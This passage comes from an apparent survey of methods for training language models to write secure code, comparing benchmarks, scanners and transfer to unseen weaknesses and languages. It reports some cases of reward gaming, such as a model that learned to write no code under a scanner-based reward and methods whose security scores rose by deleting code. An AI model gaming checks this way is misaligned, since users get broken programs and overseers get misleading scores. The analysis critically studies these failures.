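| Method | Programs read | Risky code removed | Nonsense output | Off the task | Flaw the scanners missed | Other |
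|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% | 9% | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 15% |
| Constrained decoding | 31 | 68% | 6% | 13% | 3% | 10% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the risky code is the main cause for every method. In one case, the program had to create a set of files containing random numbers. The original version worked but let a user choose a path outside the permitted folder, while the "secure" version contained only import lines and an empty function. These shares come from one model and at most 69 programs per method (SafeCoder's 25% is five programs), so the smaller percentages mean little.

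The methods also broke programs that already worked and passed every scanner. The same DeepSeek model had written 222 of these, and the published percentages imply that with SVEN, about 132 of them still passed the scanners but no longer worked. For SafeCoder the number is about 63. Some of this is probably ordinary variation, because any change to a small model alters which tasks it solves. The count also leaves out programs that went from broken to working. But not all of it can be variation, because the overall rate fell.

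One objection to the joint measure is that it gives no credit to a program that passes nine tests out of ten. Dai and colleagues therefore also used a softer score, in which a secure program that passes a fraction p of its tests earns

(eᵖ − 1) / (e − 1)

A secure program that passes half its tests scores about 0.38, and an insecure one scores zero. SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec also scored below the unmodified models on this measure.

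### Flaws that the scanners miss

A static analyzer can overstate security because of deleted code, and also because it misses some flaws. On the general tasks, CodeQL passed nearly every program from every model, tuned or not, while two other analyzers, Bearer and Bandit, passed roughly a quarter fewer. Dai and colleagues checked a small sample of SVEN's output by hand and published counts for 42 programs, 21 of which contained a flaw. CodeQL found 2 of the 21, Bandit found 3 and raised 2 false alarms, and Bearer found 9 and raised 6. Two language models used as judges flagged too many programs, 38 and 42 of the 42.

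These miss rates probably exaggerate the problem for the SVEN and SafeCoder experiments, which checked each scenario only for its targeted flaw, whereas Dai and colleagues ran general scans on open-ended tasks. But the problem is greater for a method like PromSec, which keeps revising its output until a scanner reports no flaws.

Dai and colleagues count a program as secure only if all three analyzers pass it. One false alarm is enough to fail a program, and 6 of Bearer's 15 alarms in the hand-checked sample were false, so the absolute security rates in the study are probably too low. The same rule applies to the unmodified models, so comparisons with them are more reliable than the absolute rates.

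### Rewording the prompt

He and Vechev tested rewording on a single SQL injection scenario, a program that removes an email address from a site's mailing lists. They used 16 prompt variants from an earlier study of GitHub Copilot. Some variants introduced misspellings or swapped spaces for tabs. Others rephrased or deleted the comments, changed the database library, or added a function that runs an SQL command insecurely just above the code to be written. The untuned model's security rate varied across the prompts, while SVEN's stayed at 100% on all of them. He and Vechev suggest that the trained prefix is a stronger signal than small changes to the text.

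In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) first ran the released versions of SVEN and SafeCoder on each method's own security tests, after altering the comments in the prompts. Some alterations made the comments shorter or more informal, and others changed what they implied about security. SVEN's security rate, originally 93.7%, fell by 2 to 13 points depending on the alteration. SafeCoder's, originally 89.0%, fell by 2 to 8 points.

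The choice of scenario explains much of the difference. SQL injection has more training examples than any other weakness in SVEN's data, and SVEN had already reached 100% on both of its SQL injection scenarios in the main test, so only a large disturbance would change the rate. SVEN has much less margin on other scenarios. On one null pointer scenario, for example, only 48% of its programs were secure even with the original prompt. The audit's strongest alterations also concerned security itself, while few of the 16 variants did.

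The 100% score also doesn't show whether the programs kept working, because a model that wrote an unfinished query with a placeholder would score 100% on every variant. He and Vechev derived their rewording scenario from the same email-deletion prompt on which Fu and colleagues later saw the secure-and-working rate fall by 74 points. SVEN may well still write secure code consistently across these prompts.

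Tessa and colleagues then tested the methods on CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python tasks with tests for both function and security. The figures for SVEN and SafeCoder come from 67 of these tasks, with ten programs per task. The rates below are shares of all programs requested, including requests for which the model returned nothing.

| Share of requested programs | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
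| CodeQL finds no flaw | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
| Does not work | 46.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |
| Passes the tests for function and security | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Passes the combined check, original prompts | 7.0 | 10.2 | 15.5 |
| Passes the combined check, informal wording | 3.4 | 4.3 | 15.2 |
| Passes the combined check, altered remarks on security | 9.3 | 9.4 | 17.6 |

The secure-and-working rate was between 7.0% and 15.5% with the original prompts and between 3% and 17% with changed prompts. The audit's summary describes this as a "collapse", but the largest fall was 5.9 points, for SafeCoder with informal wording, and in that test the model returned nothing for more than half of the requests. Altered remarks about security slightly raised the rate for two of the three methods. The summary also says that 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs did not work, but these are shares of all requested programs,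 not of the programs that a scanner had passed.

The combined check is doubtful. A program is supposed to pass only if CodeQL, Bandit, a language model judge and the tests all approve it, so the combined check can't pass more programs than the tests alone, but the table shows it passing more for every method. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the combined rates are almost identical to the language model's approval rates, which suggests that its verdicts decided the result. The effect of rewording is clearer in the tests alone, where PromSec's pass rate falls from 13.3% to 4.8% with informal wording and to 3.1% with altered remarks on security, and SVEN's falls from 5.8% to 2.1% and 1.3%.

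The audit reports that static analyzers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. That ratio divides CodeQL's figure by the share of programs that pass tests for both function and security, so programs that are secure but don't work count as CodeQL errors. Some of the broken programs are close to correct. For example, PromSec produced a script that generates a suitably long RSA key, but it failed because the test required a function with a particular name.

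Tessa and colleagues did not test the same models without the security methods, so a low rate might mean that the methods damage the models or only that the models are weak. SVEN's CodeGen models solve few exercises even before security training.

PromSec shows most clearly that a security score can rise while fewer programs work. Its score from Bandit alone rose under every alteration, from 88% to between 90% and 98%. Tessa and colleagues suggest that harder inputs trigger more rounds of repair. But on CodeSecEval, the share of its programs that did not work rose from 60% to 71% and 76% under the two changes, so the extra rounds may have removed more of the code.

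### What remains of the gains on held-out weaknesses

SVEN's average gain of 14.6 points, over 29 scenarios with untrained weaknesses, was measured only in the security rate. On CodeGuard+, an 18.3-point gain in that rate fell to 3.1 points, about a sixth, when the code also had to work. If SVEN's gain on untrained weaknesses shrank in the same proportion, about 2.5 points would remain, a difference that could easily come from the choice of scenarios. This is a rough estimate, because the CodeGuard+ figure mixes trained and untrained weaknesses.

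Fu and colleagues did separate the two. With the better sampling method, SVEN's secure-and-working rate was 51.1% on the 33 prompts for trained weaknesses and 27.9% on the other 58. They conclude that prefix tuning does not generalize, but they give no matching figures for the untuned model, and the 58 prompts may just be harder. The overall rates do set a limit. SVEN beat the untuned model by only 2.5 points across all 91 prompts. Even if it had gained nothing on the trained weaknesses, its average gain on the untrained ones would be

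2.5 × 91 / 58 ≈ 4 points

and any gain on the trained ones makes this smaller.

The only direct comparison on the 58 prompts used constrained decoding. In that test, 44.3% of the untuned model's programs were both secure and working, against 39.8% of SVEN's. The constraints already put the safe functions and checks into the code, so SVEN's prefix had little to add, but it still lowered the share of programs that worked from 58.1% to 51.4%. The prefix therefore seems to make code less likely to work even for weaknesses outside the training data, whether or not the security gain extends to them.

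These critiques also rest on small or older models, which Dai and colleagues chose to match the original studies. Newer models are a fairer test of SVEN because they write working code more often to begin with. In *DeepGuard*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained SVEN and SafeCoder on recent open models while testing a method of their own. On the four models with complete figures for SVEN, the untuned versions wrote code that was both secure and working 57% to 70% of the time, and SVEN changed that rate by +0.9, −0.8, +4.0 and −0.7 points. SafeCoder raised the rate by 5.5 points on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B but lowered it by 16.9 points on the 3-billion-parameter version, where the share of code that worked fell from 91.0% to 63.9%. SVEN's balance between security and function depends on settings chosen for each model, and a team testing its own method may not have found the best ones. Still,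 these results agree with the CodeGuard+ figures that SVEN has almost no benefit when security and function are measured together.

It would be wrong to conclude that security fine-tuning can never pass a joint test on new weaknesses. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, used SVEN's 803 training pairs in a different way. They trained one copy of a model on the secure programs and another on the insecure ones, in both cases concentrating on the tokens where the two programs differ. Subtracting the original weights W from each copy gives two directions of change, s and v, and the final model has the weights

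W + s − θv

where θ controls how strongly the model moves away from the insecure direction. Because the starting point is the securely trained copy, Wang and colleagues expected it to keep the model's ability to write working code. Across six recent open models, the secure-and-working rate on CodeGuard+ prompts rose by 2.1 to 36.0 points, and on 12 scenarios whose CWEs the training data did not include, the gain reached 39.1 points for the best model.

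That is much stronger evidence than a security rate, but the 12 scenarios are fairly close to the training data. Three are the buffer scenarios from SVEN's held-out test, which resemble trained ones. Another puts a visitor's text into a web response, as the trained cross-site scripting cases do. Four more load YAML, which StarCoder-1B learned to do safely from ordinary instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues measure their gains against the untuned model, so some of the improvement on those four may not come from the security examples.

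## Does teaching a model to reason about security carry over better than teaching it fixes?

SVEN, SafeCoder and the task-vector method all teach security with finished programs, mostly paired with insecure versions, and push the model towards the tokens that make a program safe. Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before they answer, so developers can also train them on traces that ask what an attacker might do and then plan a defence. Training on such traces should carry over better to held-out weaknesses, because asking whether a user controls a value helps with database queries, file names and array indexes, whereas a preference for `safe_load` helps only with YAML files. The evidence suggests that it does, but most of it comes from one experiment, and the published table of its results contains an error.

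### Testing by running the code

That experiment uses CWEval, a benchmark from Peng, Cui and colleagues (*CWEVAL*, 2025). Its 119 tasks cover 31 CWEs in Python, C, C++, JavaScript and Go. Each task gives the first line of a function and a plain description of what the function should do, with no hint about security. Eleven tasks concern memory errors and exist only in C.

Peng and colleagues avoided static analyzers because small differences in code can cause them to give wrong results. For example, they wrote two unsafe web address checks that a CodeQL rule for such flaws missed, and a safe one that it flagged. CWEval instead runs the program and tests its behavior. Where an attacker could make a program hang, the test sets a time limit. For reads outside a buffer, it compiles the program with a tool that reports illegal memory accesses. Each task also comes with a secure solution that passes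 every test and an insecure one that passes only the functional tests, which shows that the flaw is real and that a programmer can avoid it while keeping the program working.

SafeCoder did badly on this test. Peng and colleagues compared CodeLlama-7B with the fine-tuned version that SafeCoder's developers had released. The working rate fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the secure-and-working rate from 13.8% to 7.4%. The number of working programs therefore halved, while the share of them that were secure hardly changed, from 45% to 48%. SafeCoder's training also included ordinary instruction tuning, which may account for some of the loss.

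### SecPI trains on reasoning traces

*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), published in April by a group that includes He and Vechev, presents a method for reasoning models. It starts from KodCode, a general collection of about 487,000 synthetic coding problems with solutions and tests. A language model, o3-mini, reads each problem and its solution and lists the CWEs that a plausible solution might contain. This filter keeps 1,327 problems, all with Python solutions, which cover 100 CWEs. The most frequent are uncontrolled recursion, path traversal and error messages that reveal too much. About 71% of the problems are easy.

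A stronger model, DeepSeek R1, is then the teacher. It receives each problem with an added instruction to list the CWEs that could arise, write working code, and check that the code contains none of them. The instruction does not include the filter's list, so the teacher has to find the weaknesses itself.

In the last step, the student model trains on the teacher's traces and answers with the security instruction removed from the prompt. This teaches it to reason about security without being told to. The method needs no security fixes from real projects, no static analyzer and no insecure versions of programs, so it avoids the shortage of clean examples that limited SafeCoder.

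One CWEval task shows the intended effect. It requires a C function that returns a welcome message containing a username, for display on a web page. Before training, QwQ 32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, produced code that copied the name straight into the message, which allows cross-site scripting (CWE-79). After training, the model's reasoning still began with buffer sizes, but it then returned to the task description and took into account that a browser would display the text. The reasoning named CWE-79, and the new code replaced the five characters that have a special meaning in HTML.

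Wang and colleagues also searched the traces for security vocabulary. The share of QwQ's traces on CWEval with at least one word from a general list, such as "attack" or "sanitize", rose from 45.5% before training to 100% after. The share with words specific to the weakness at issue rose from 14.5% to 51.8%. The trained model thus always considers security but mentions the relevant weakness only about half the time. Keyword matching is crude, so the true share could be higher.

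| CWEval | Secure-and-working rate, before | Same model with the security instruction | After SecPI | Secure share of working code | Implied working rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 57.5 → 87.5 | 83.8 → 71.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 46.9 | 48.1 | 54.1 | 63.4 → 85.2 | 74.0 → 63.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 29.6 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 53.7 → 75.4 | 55.1 → 49.2 |
| Llama 70B | 40.8 | 46.7 | 49.2 | 60.9 → 79.8 | 67.0 → 61.7 |

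The second, third and fourth models in the table are versions of Qwen and Llama that had already learned to reason by training on DeepSeek R1's output. The last column is the secure-and-working rate divided by the secure share. It is exact only if the secure share was calculated over all working programs pooled together, so the decimals may be slightly off.

After training, all four models wrote more programs that were both secure and working, but fewer working programs overall. Of every 100 programs that QwQ wrote before training, about 48 were secure and working, 36 worked but contained a flaw, and 16 did not work. After training, the numbers were about 62, 9 and 29. Working programs with a flaw therefore fell by about 27, while secure, working programs rose by about 14 and broken ones by about 13. For Qwen 32B, broken programs rose more than secure, working ones. This is still a much better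 tradeoff than SVEN's on CodeGuard+, where the working rate fell by more than the secure-and-working rate rose.

Two of the four models got worse at general coding. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style problems, QwQ's score fell from 59.4% to 52.6% and Qwen 14B's from 52.0% to 45.0%, while the other two models improved by about two points.

The security instruction column shows that QwQ reached 60.7% without training when its prompt asked it to list and rule out CWEs. Training added only 1.5 points to that result, and between 2.5 and 6 points to what the other models achieved with the instruction. Much of SecPI's gain therefore comes from knowledge that the models already had but did not use unless prompted. If so, training only has to teach a model to check for weaknesses without being asked, and doesn't need an example of every weakness.

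### Training on injection and testing on memory safety

Wang and colleagues tested this on QwQ 32B. They sorted the related CWEs by hand into two groups. The injection group has 27 types, in which untrusted text reaches an interpreter, a file system or a web page. The memory-safety group has 15, including buffer overflows, null pointers, integer overflow and excessive memory use. They trained the model only on problems whose CWEs all belonged to one group, then tested it on the CWEval tasks for the other. They reported the following results, with the change from the untrained model in brackets.

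| As published | Injection → memory safety | Memory safety → injection |
|---|---|---|
| Secure-and-working rate | 73.3 (+8.9) | 89.3 (+24.8) |
| Secure share of working code | 51.3 (+26.0) | 68.8 (+39.3) |

These numbers cannot be right, because the share of programs that are both secure and working cannot exceed the share that are secure. The first column would require 143% of programs to work.

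The names of the two measures are probably not swapped. Swapping them back would mean that training raised the working rate from 39% to 70% on the memory tasks and from 46% to 77% on the injection tasks. That is implausible, because QwQ's working rate on the whole benchmark was 84% before training and fell afterwards.

A more likely explanation is that the table's rows and columns were swapped, so the rows are the two experiments and the columns are the two measures. On that reading, the model trained on injection would score 73.3% for secure and working code on memory tasks, with a secure share of 89.3%. The model trained on memory safety would score 51.3% on injection tasks, with a secure share of 68.8%. The implied working rates fall from 99.8% to 82.1% for the first model and from 85.8% to 74.6% for the second, similar to the fall on the whole benchmark.

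This reading also agrees better with the abstract, where Wang and colleagues report a gain of 9.9% for the model trained on injection. The table lists 8.9 points for that experiment. The 9.9% isn't the same gain in relative terms, since 8.9 points on a starting rate of 64.4% would be about 14%. The mismatch is probably an error in one digit. The project's web page also gives 9.9.

Because the repair to the table is a guess, the sizes of the gains are weak evidence. Their direction is more reliable, because every change is positive in any arrangement of the table.

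### How separate the two groups are

The two groups differ from each other much more than the trained and held-out weaknesses in SVEN's test do. Limiting how much memory a program may use has little in common with escaping HTML, and a token-level preference learned from one would not help with the other.

The programming language increases the distance further. SecPI's training problems are all in Python, which manages memory itself, so an ordinary Python program can't overflow a buffer. The most common memory-safety type among them is excessive memory allocation. A model trained on the memory-safety group therefore learned mostly from problems about resource limits and similar errors, while a model trained on the injection group was probably tested mostly on C programs.

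The groups also overlap in places. The injection group contains CWE-20, improper input validation, one of the broadest entries in MITRE's catalogue. The memory-safety group contains CWE-129, improper validation of an array index, which the catalogue treats as a special case of CWE-20. The injection group also contains CWE-676, the use of dangerous functions. The standard example is C's `strcpy`, a common cause of buffer overflows. Python problems would rarely involve `strcpy`, so this overlap probably matters less than the one in input validation.

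The teacher's reasoning traces may also have covered weaknesses from the held-out group. Wang and colleagues excluded problems by the CWE labels that o3-mini had given them, but they describe no similar filter on the teacher's text. The teacher was told to list any CWE that might arise. In a problem about reading a user's file, it could easily have discussed path traversal and then the danger of loading a huge file into memory, and the student would have read both.

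The memory-safety test is also small. If it consists mostly of CWEval's 11 C-only memory tasks, one task going from always failing to always passing would raise the score by about 9 points, which is the whole reported gain. The gain on injection tasks is larger and is probably based on more tasks.

The experiment also doesn't isolate reasoning as the cause. QwQ 32B is a far stronger model than those in the SVEN and SafeCoder studies, and a stronger model might also generalize better from fixes. A direct test would train QwQ twice on the same problems, once with the traces and once with only the final code. SecPI's ablations vary the prompt, the teacher, the amount of data and the kind of problem, but they don't include this comparison. The results also don't allow a transfer fraction to be calculated and compared with the earlier ones. That would require the gain on memory tasks after training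 on memory problems, and the table gives only the results for the opposite group.

### PurpCode teaches rules and then rewards clean scans

The earlier *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) also trained models to reason about security, but with much more guidance. It taught them both to write secure code and to refuse to help with cyberattacks. In the first stage, a model answers prompts while seeing written rules, including hints about the specific flaw each prompt tends to provoke. For a request to load a YAML file, for example, the reasoning should cite improper input validation and recommend `safe_load`. The model then trains on the answers that pass automatic checks.

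The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. On security prompts, the reward depends on CodeGuru, a static analyzer from Amazon. Liu and colleagues found that the model learned to write no code, so they changed the reward. An answer now earns the full amount only if it contains code that passes the analyzer, and a refusal earns 0.8.

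PurpCode trains on as many weakness types as possible, so that few remain unseen. It builds its prompts from insecure programs that cover 90 CWEs. Where real examples were missing, a language model wrote programs that break a given rule. The paper compares PurpCode with other methods on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Qwen2.5-14B | Untuned | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode, rules only | PurpCode, both stages |
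|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec: CodeQL finds no flaw | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| CWEval, Python tasks: secure and working | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

PurpCode's two training stages together raised the CodeQL score by 59 points and the CWEval score by 4. All five CWEval scores are multiples of four, which suggests a set of 25 tasks with one answer each. If so, the fully trained PurpCode model solved one more task than the untuned model, and ProSec, which trains on repaired programs without reasoning traces, solved two more. SafeCoder had almost the same CodeQL score as PurpCode but solved seven fewer tasks than the untuned model.

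A likely reason for the small gain is that PurpCode's reward for security prompts includes no functional test. The model has to write some code, but the code does not have to do what the user asked. Training tests correctness on separate coding problems, just as the early evaluations of SVEN measured security and function on different tasks. The two stages preserved general coding ability well, with scores on two sets of short exercises within three points of the original model's.

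Wang and colleagues tested a PurpCode model on all of CWEval's languages, and 30.9% of its answers were both secure and working, about half the 62.2% for QwQ trained with SecPI. These results are weak evidence about which training method is better, because PurpCode started from an ordinary instruction-following model and SecPI from one that was already good at reasoning through code. On LiveCodeBench, the PurpCode model scored 26.3%, while QwQ scored 59.4% before any security training. The share of working code that is also secure depends less on general coding skill. It was 64.1% for the PurpCode model, compared with 57.5% for QwQ before security training and 87.5% after SecPI.

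Teaching a model to reason about security does not guarantee a large gain on a joint test. In PurpCode's first stage, hints name the flaw for each prompt, while SecPI's teacher model has to find it. That difference could affect how well the reasoning habit carries over, but the two projects differ in too many other ways for their scores to show whether it does.

### Self-play at the risky line

Better training on fixes might achieve the same transfer without any reasoning traces. Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose Tree-like Self-Play in *Learn from Your Mistakes* (ICML 2026). The method is based on the observation that a flaw often begins at one identifiable place, which they call a risk node. An example is the point where a C programmer chooses between `strcpy`, which copies text without checking its length, and `strncpy`, which takes a limit.

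The C and C++ data consist of 1,353 functions from security fixes, in the repaired version only. A language model marked the risk nodes in each function. To check these labels, two security experts independently annotated 15% of the data. The experts agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the model agreed almost as closely with their joint verdict (0.86).

Training then proceeds in rounds. At each risk node, the model from the previous round receives the secure function up to that point and writes its own continuation. The new model learns to prefer the secure original to this continuation. Write y for the secure function, y′ for the version with the model's own ending, and p_old for the probabilities under the previous round's model. The loss at one node is

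loss = log(1 + exp(−[f(y) − f(y′)])), with f(y) = λ · log(p(y) / p_old(y))

where λ sets the strength of the preference. The loss for a function is the average over its risk nodes.

In an invented example with λ = 1, the new model starts a round identical to the old one, so both values of f are zero and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the secure function and halves that of the model's own version, the two values become 0.69 and −0.69, and the loss falls to log 1.25 ≈ 0.22.

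The two versions are identical up to the risk node, so that part cancels out of the difference. Everything after the node still counts, including lines unrelated to security, while SafeCoder's mask is narrower. Self-play has the advantage that the rejected code is what this model would have written, whereas SafeCoder uses flaws from other programmers' projects. However, the published algorithm never checks that the continuation is insecure, so if the model already chooses `strncpy`, the training still treats its version as the worse one.

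For Python, Chen and colleagues trained on SafeCoder's data and used CodeQL to check the code generated for 121 prompts. CodeLlama-7B's pass rate was 55.0% untuned, 57.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on secure code, 73.7% with SafeCoder and 75.8% with Tree-like Self-Play. Tree-like Self-Play therefore beat ordinary fine-tuning by 18.8 percentage points, but its lead over SafeCoder amounts to two or three prompts.

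### Are the unseen weaknesses unseen?

To test transfer to new weaknesses, Chen and colleagues trained models on C and C++ functions covering 110 CWEs and tested them on 150 samples covering 40 CWEs. A language model counted the flaws.

| Flaws found in the test on 40 CWEs | Untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-play without risk nodes | Tree-like Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 | 50 | 42 | 34 |
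| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 58 | 41 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 | 56 | 46 | 32 |

Chen and colleagues report a 24.5% reduction in flaws in their abstract and 32% in their introduction. The first figure is about the average reduction compared with the untuned models, which was 47% for CodeLlama and 13% and 14% for the two Qwen models. The second is for CodeLlama alone, where the method produced 34 flaws and ordinary fine-tuning produced 50. CodeLlama accounts for most of the average. The Qwen models each produced only four or five fewer flaws in 150 samples than they did untuned, a difference that could disappear with a slightly different judge.

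It is also unclear whether training left out the 40 CWEs. Chen and colleagues call them previously unseen when describing the data, and the counts fit, since their source collection covers 150 CWEs and 110 + 40 = 150. But in the results, they describe the 40 as the types in CodeQL's standard benchmark, which they say experts widely recognize as critical. Leaving all of those out would have removed many of the most common weaknesses from the training data. They list neither the 40 nor the 110, so readers can't check for overlap.

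Even if the training and test sets share no CWE numbers, they might still contain closely related weaknesses, such as CWE-120 and CWE-121, which are both buffer overflows that a programmer prevents by checking a length.

The C and C++ test also counts flaws without checking whether the code works. Ordinary fine-tuning nearly doubled the flaws in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's output, from 30 to 58, which Chen and colleagues attribute to memorized fixes. But it also raised the model's score on a set of short Python exercises from 51.6% to 73.3%. Flaws and exercise scores both rose for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model too, while both fell for CodeLlama. Perhaps the fine-tuned Qwen models wrote fuller programs, giving the judge more code in which to find flaws. In that case, part of Tree-like Self-Play's advantage over fine-tuning would reflect how much code the models wrote.

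Compared with self-play without risk nodes, the method reduced unchecked return values from 12 to 0 and cross-site scripting from 36 to 16. But null pointer errors rose from 7 to 14, uses of freed memory from 3 to 7, and reads outside a buffer from 11 to 16. Chen and colleagues explain that in the first group, the unsafe decision and its consequence are in the same place, while in the second they may be many lines apart. The method's loss concentrates on single decision points, which suits the first group. Reasoning traces might do better on the second, since a trace can follow a value through a whole function, but SecPI does not report its scores on memory-safety tasks by type.

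### Reinforcement learning and retrieval

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecCoderX, which uses reinforcement learning with a different source of reward. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter detector to reason in writing and then classify whether a program contains a given CWE. They rewarded a code model whenever the detector classified its program as free of the weakness that the prompt was designed to provoke. The 24,000 prompts cover 24 CWEs and five languages. On four collections of labelled programs, the detector found 81% of the flaws, but only 59% of its alarms were correct.

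To discourage the model from deleting code, the reward also compares each program with the one the original model wrote. A program earns 2 points if it is secure, 1 point if its length is between 70% and 150% of the original's, and a little more for similar structure. It loses 2 points if it has lost over half its lines. This penalty deters empty functions, but it doesn't apply to a program that drops two risky lines out of ten. If the parts are simply added, a program that omits the dangerous operation can therefore still score higher than a working one with a flaw.

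Wu and colleagues report that the method raised a combined measure of security and correctness by about 10%, while earlier methods lowered it by between 14% and 54%. The figure is an average over whole benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from weaknesses outside the 24. The judge also needs a named CWE, which limits the reward to weaknesses listed in advance.

*RESCUE* (2025) adds retrieved security knowledge to the prompt without changing the code model, as SecCoder does. Its evaluation more clearly separates the CodeGuard+ prompts into CWEs that its knowledge base covers and CWEs that it doesn't. Gains were larger on the covered CWEs but still averaged 3.9 points on the others. *RESCUE* explains the gains on uncovered CWEs in two ways. Some weaknesses are variants of each other, such as different buffer overflows, so an example of one helps with another. The knowledge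 base also contains written guidelines, which apply more widely than any single repaired program. The first explanation describes the same near-transfer that SVEN showed. The guidelines are closer to what SecPI's traces supply, but the 3.9-point average combines both effects, so we can't tell how much the guidelines contributed.

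## Do the gains reach programming languages absent from training?

SecPI's memory-safety test probably changed the language, from Python to C, as well as the weakness. The two are hard to separate because many weaknesses depend on how a language works. SQL injection can occur in any language that sends text to a database, and the fix is much the same everywhere. A buffer overflow requires a language that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory, as C does. Python, Java and Go check each index while the program runs.

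### Why a new language usually brings new weaknesses

Language and weakness type are closely linked in SafeCoder's training data. Of the 23 CWEs that He and colleagues collected from GitHub, 12 appear in only one language. Seven appear in C or C++, and six of those appear in no other language. If a model were trained only on the C and C++ examples and tested on the JavaScript ones, almost every test would involve a weakness it had not seen.

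Liu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they collected insecure Python for PurpCode. Many existing datasets are mainly C and C++, so they had a language model translate 58,000 snippets into Python. The static analyzer confirmed a flaw in only 3% of the translations, compared with 24% of the Python snippets taken from a public vulnerability database. The model may have repaired some flaws, and some of the original labels were probably wrong. But many C flaws have no equivalent in Python, so translation could not have preserved them.

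For this reason, researchers often choose languages to suit the weaknesses they study. *When Code Crosses Borders* (2025), a study of how safely models translate programs, pairs Java and PHP with Python and Go to cover web applications. It pairs C and C++ only with Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors.

### From Python to C, C++, JavaScript and Go

The CWEval benchmark comes closer to changing only the language. Peng and colleagues kept its tasks free of outside libraries as far as possible, which makes it easier to write the same task in several languages. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) lists 31 tasks in C, 21 in C++, 19 in Go, 23 in JavaScript and 25 in Python. Of the 94 tasks outside Python, 11 are memory tasks that exist only in C, and most of the others test weaknesses that Python programs can also have.

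Wang and colleagues used those 94 tasks to test SecPI on languages absent from its security training. All four models improved on both measures. The published table gives the gains but not the scores, and it does not break down the results by language.

The Python gain can be worked out from the overall gain. Wang and colleagues left out one Python task because its test kept using up the machine's memory, so 24 Python tasks remained. If every task counts equally, then

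118 × overall gain = 94 × gain outside Python + 24 × gain in Python

For Llama 70B, this gives (118 × 8.4 − 94 × 4.5) / 24 ≈ 24 points in Python.

| Model | Secure-and-working rate, all tasks | Outside Python | Python (calculated) | Secure share of working code, all tasks | Outside Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | +14.0 | +14.0 | about +14 | +30.0 | +31.0 |
| Qwen 32B | +7.2 | +5.3 | about +15 | +21.8 | +19.2 |
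| Qwen 14B | +7.5 | +6.1 | about +13 | +21.7 | +23.7 |
| Llama 70B | +8.4 | +4.5 | about +24 | +18.9 | +18.5 |

On average, the rate of code that was both secure and working rose by about 16 points in Python and 7.5 points in other languages, a little under half as much. QwQ gained equally in both, while Llama gained about a fifth as much outside Python as in it. The smaller gains are less certain, since 4.5 points on 94 tasks is about four tasks.

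The share of working code that was secure rose almost as much outside Python as it did overall. Checking for weaknesses therefore seems to carry over well to other languages, and the loss is mostly in getting programs to work. Either the models were already weaker in C and C++, so fewer working programs could benefit, or training on Python answers harmed their code more in other languages. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

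Reasoning traces have an advantage over code alone in carrying security gains to new languages, because the same reasoning can apply in each. The fact that a browser will display a user's name matters equally in Python and C, and the model only has to know how to escape text in the language it is using. The C welcome message that QwQ learned to write safely is an example. The size of this advantage is unknown without a comparison with training on code alone.

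### From C and C++ to Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby

Chen and colleagues trained models with Tree-like Self-Play on C and C++ functions only, then tested them in other languages on task descriptions that GPT-4o wrote for programs in SafeCoder's public data. Their abstract lists Python, Go and JavaScript as the test languages, and the experiment section adds Ruby. The table shows how many flaws the models' answers contained.

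| Flaws found | Untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-play without risk nodes | Tree-like Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 115 | 110 | 103 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 106 | 140 | 142 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 93 | 107 | 130 | 41 |

Taken at face value, the results show that Tree-like Self-Play removed 18% of CodeLlama's flaws and about half of the two Qwen models' flaws. This would be impressive, because the gains would have carried over to very different weaknesses as well as new languages. In He and colleagues' SafeCoder data, 70% of the examples in the four test languages concern path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting, SQL injection or unsafe deserialization, while C and C++ fixes deal largely with memory.

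However, the table may not show the cross-language test. For their main C and C++ test, Chen and colleagues report CodeLlama counts of 115 untuned, 103 with plain self-play and 94 with their method, the same as those in the table. Two tests in different languages are unlikely to produce identical counts by chance, so the paper probably reports one set of results for both tests.

The sizes of the gains also fit a test on C and C++ better than a test on a new language. On held-out weaknesses within C and C++, the method removed only 13% and 14% of the Qwen models' flaws. The table's reduction of about half would be odd if both the weaknesses and the language were new, but not if both were in the training data.

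Even if the table is correct, it gives only totals over all the test languages, so a large improvement in Python could hide a lack of improvement in Go. Without counts for each language, this experiment is weak evidence of transfer between languages. Chen and colleagues cite stable HumanEval scores as evidence that the models still write correct code in the test languages, but HumanEval contains only Python exercises.

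### SafeCoder treats each language as a separate case

He et al. seem to have expected less transfer, since SafeCoder treats each combination of CWE and language as its own class. If a class has fewer than 20 examples (40 for general-purpose models), training repeats randomly chosen ones to reach that number. The data contain 21 SQL injection examples in Ruby but only eight in Go, so training repeats Go examples to make up the difference.

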